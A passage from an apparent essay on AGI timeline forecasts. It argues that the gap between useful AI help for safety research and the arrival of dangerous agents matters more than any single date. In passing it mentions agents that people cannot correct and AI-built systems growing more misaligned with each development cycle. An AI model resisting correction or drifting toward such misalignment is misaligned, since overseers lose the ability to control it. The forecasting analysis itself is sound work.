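People who expected rapid progress have a mixed record. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a forecast of the next five years. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten considers it mostly right up to 2025, though Kokotajlo expected a wave of AI propaganda that never came. Alexander was helping him with AI 2027 at the time of this assessment, so he isn't a neutral judge. The AI 2027 group has since moved its dates back by several years and then forward again, all within 20 months. It was right to respond to new evidence, but swings this large make its latest date alone a poor basis for planning. Well-informed insiders can also expect too little progress. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt predicted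 AI would speed up AI research by 15% to 30% in 2026, well below METR's estimate.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five groups of forecasters and finds that all had shortened their estimates of the time until AGI and that none seems especially reliable. It concludes that the forecasts don't establish that AGI will arrive soon but don't rule it out, which still seems right.

### Why the order matters more than the date

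Even if we knew exactly when AGI would arrive, we wouldn't know how long successors would have between the arrival of safe, transformative help and that of dangerous agents. They would have six years if the help came in 2030 and the danger in 2036, but only one if the help came in 2045 and the danger in 2046. If Byrnes is right about takeoff, people could have two years or less to study a new paradigm, whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050.

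Separate forecasts of the two events aren't enough either, because the gap depends on how the two dates are correlated. Suppose the help is equally likely to arrive in 2028 or 2034, and the danger in 2030 or 2036. If fast progress brings both forward and slow progress delays both, successors always get two years of help before the danger. If the dates are independent, the average gap is still two years, but successors have a 50% chance of getting two years, a 25% chance of getting eight, and a 25% chance of facing the danger four years before the help arrives.

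The dates are probably correlated if the danger comes from more capable language models, since the same advances would bring both. The correlation is weaker if the danger comes from a new paradigm.

The AI Futures Project's forecast implies that the gap could be very short. It predicts that AI able to take over AI research will arrive in 2027, and that AI able to do all white-collar work might follow by the end of that year. The group also thinks that the systems these AIs build would probably become more misaligned with each cycle of development. If the Forecasting Research Institute's later dates are right, researchers may have decades to prepare, but they have no particular reason to expect AI help early in that period.

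Forecasters could estimate whether a language model will do most of safety research reliably before somebody builds an agent that people can't correct. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in May and June 2026 about major risks under specified scenarios of AI progress, so that it could partly separate the effect of rapid progress from everything else. The Institute could use the same method to describe such a language model and ask how many months would then pass before somebody built the agent. It would also need to ask how likely the agent is to come first.
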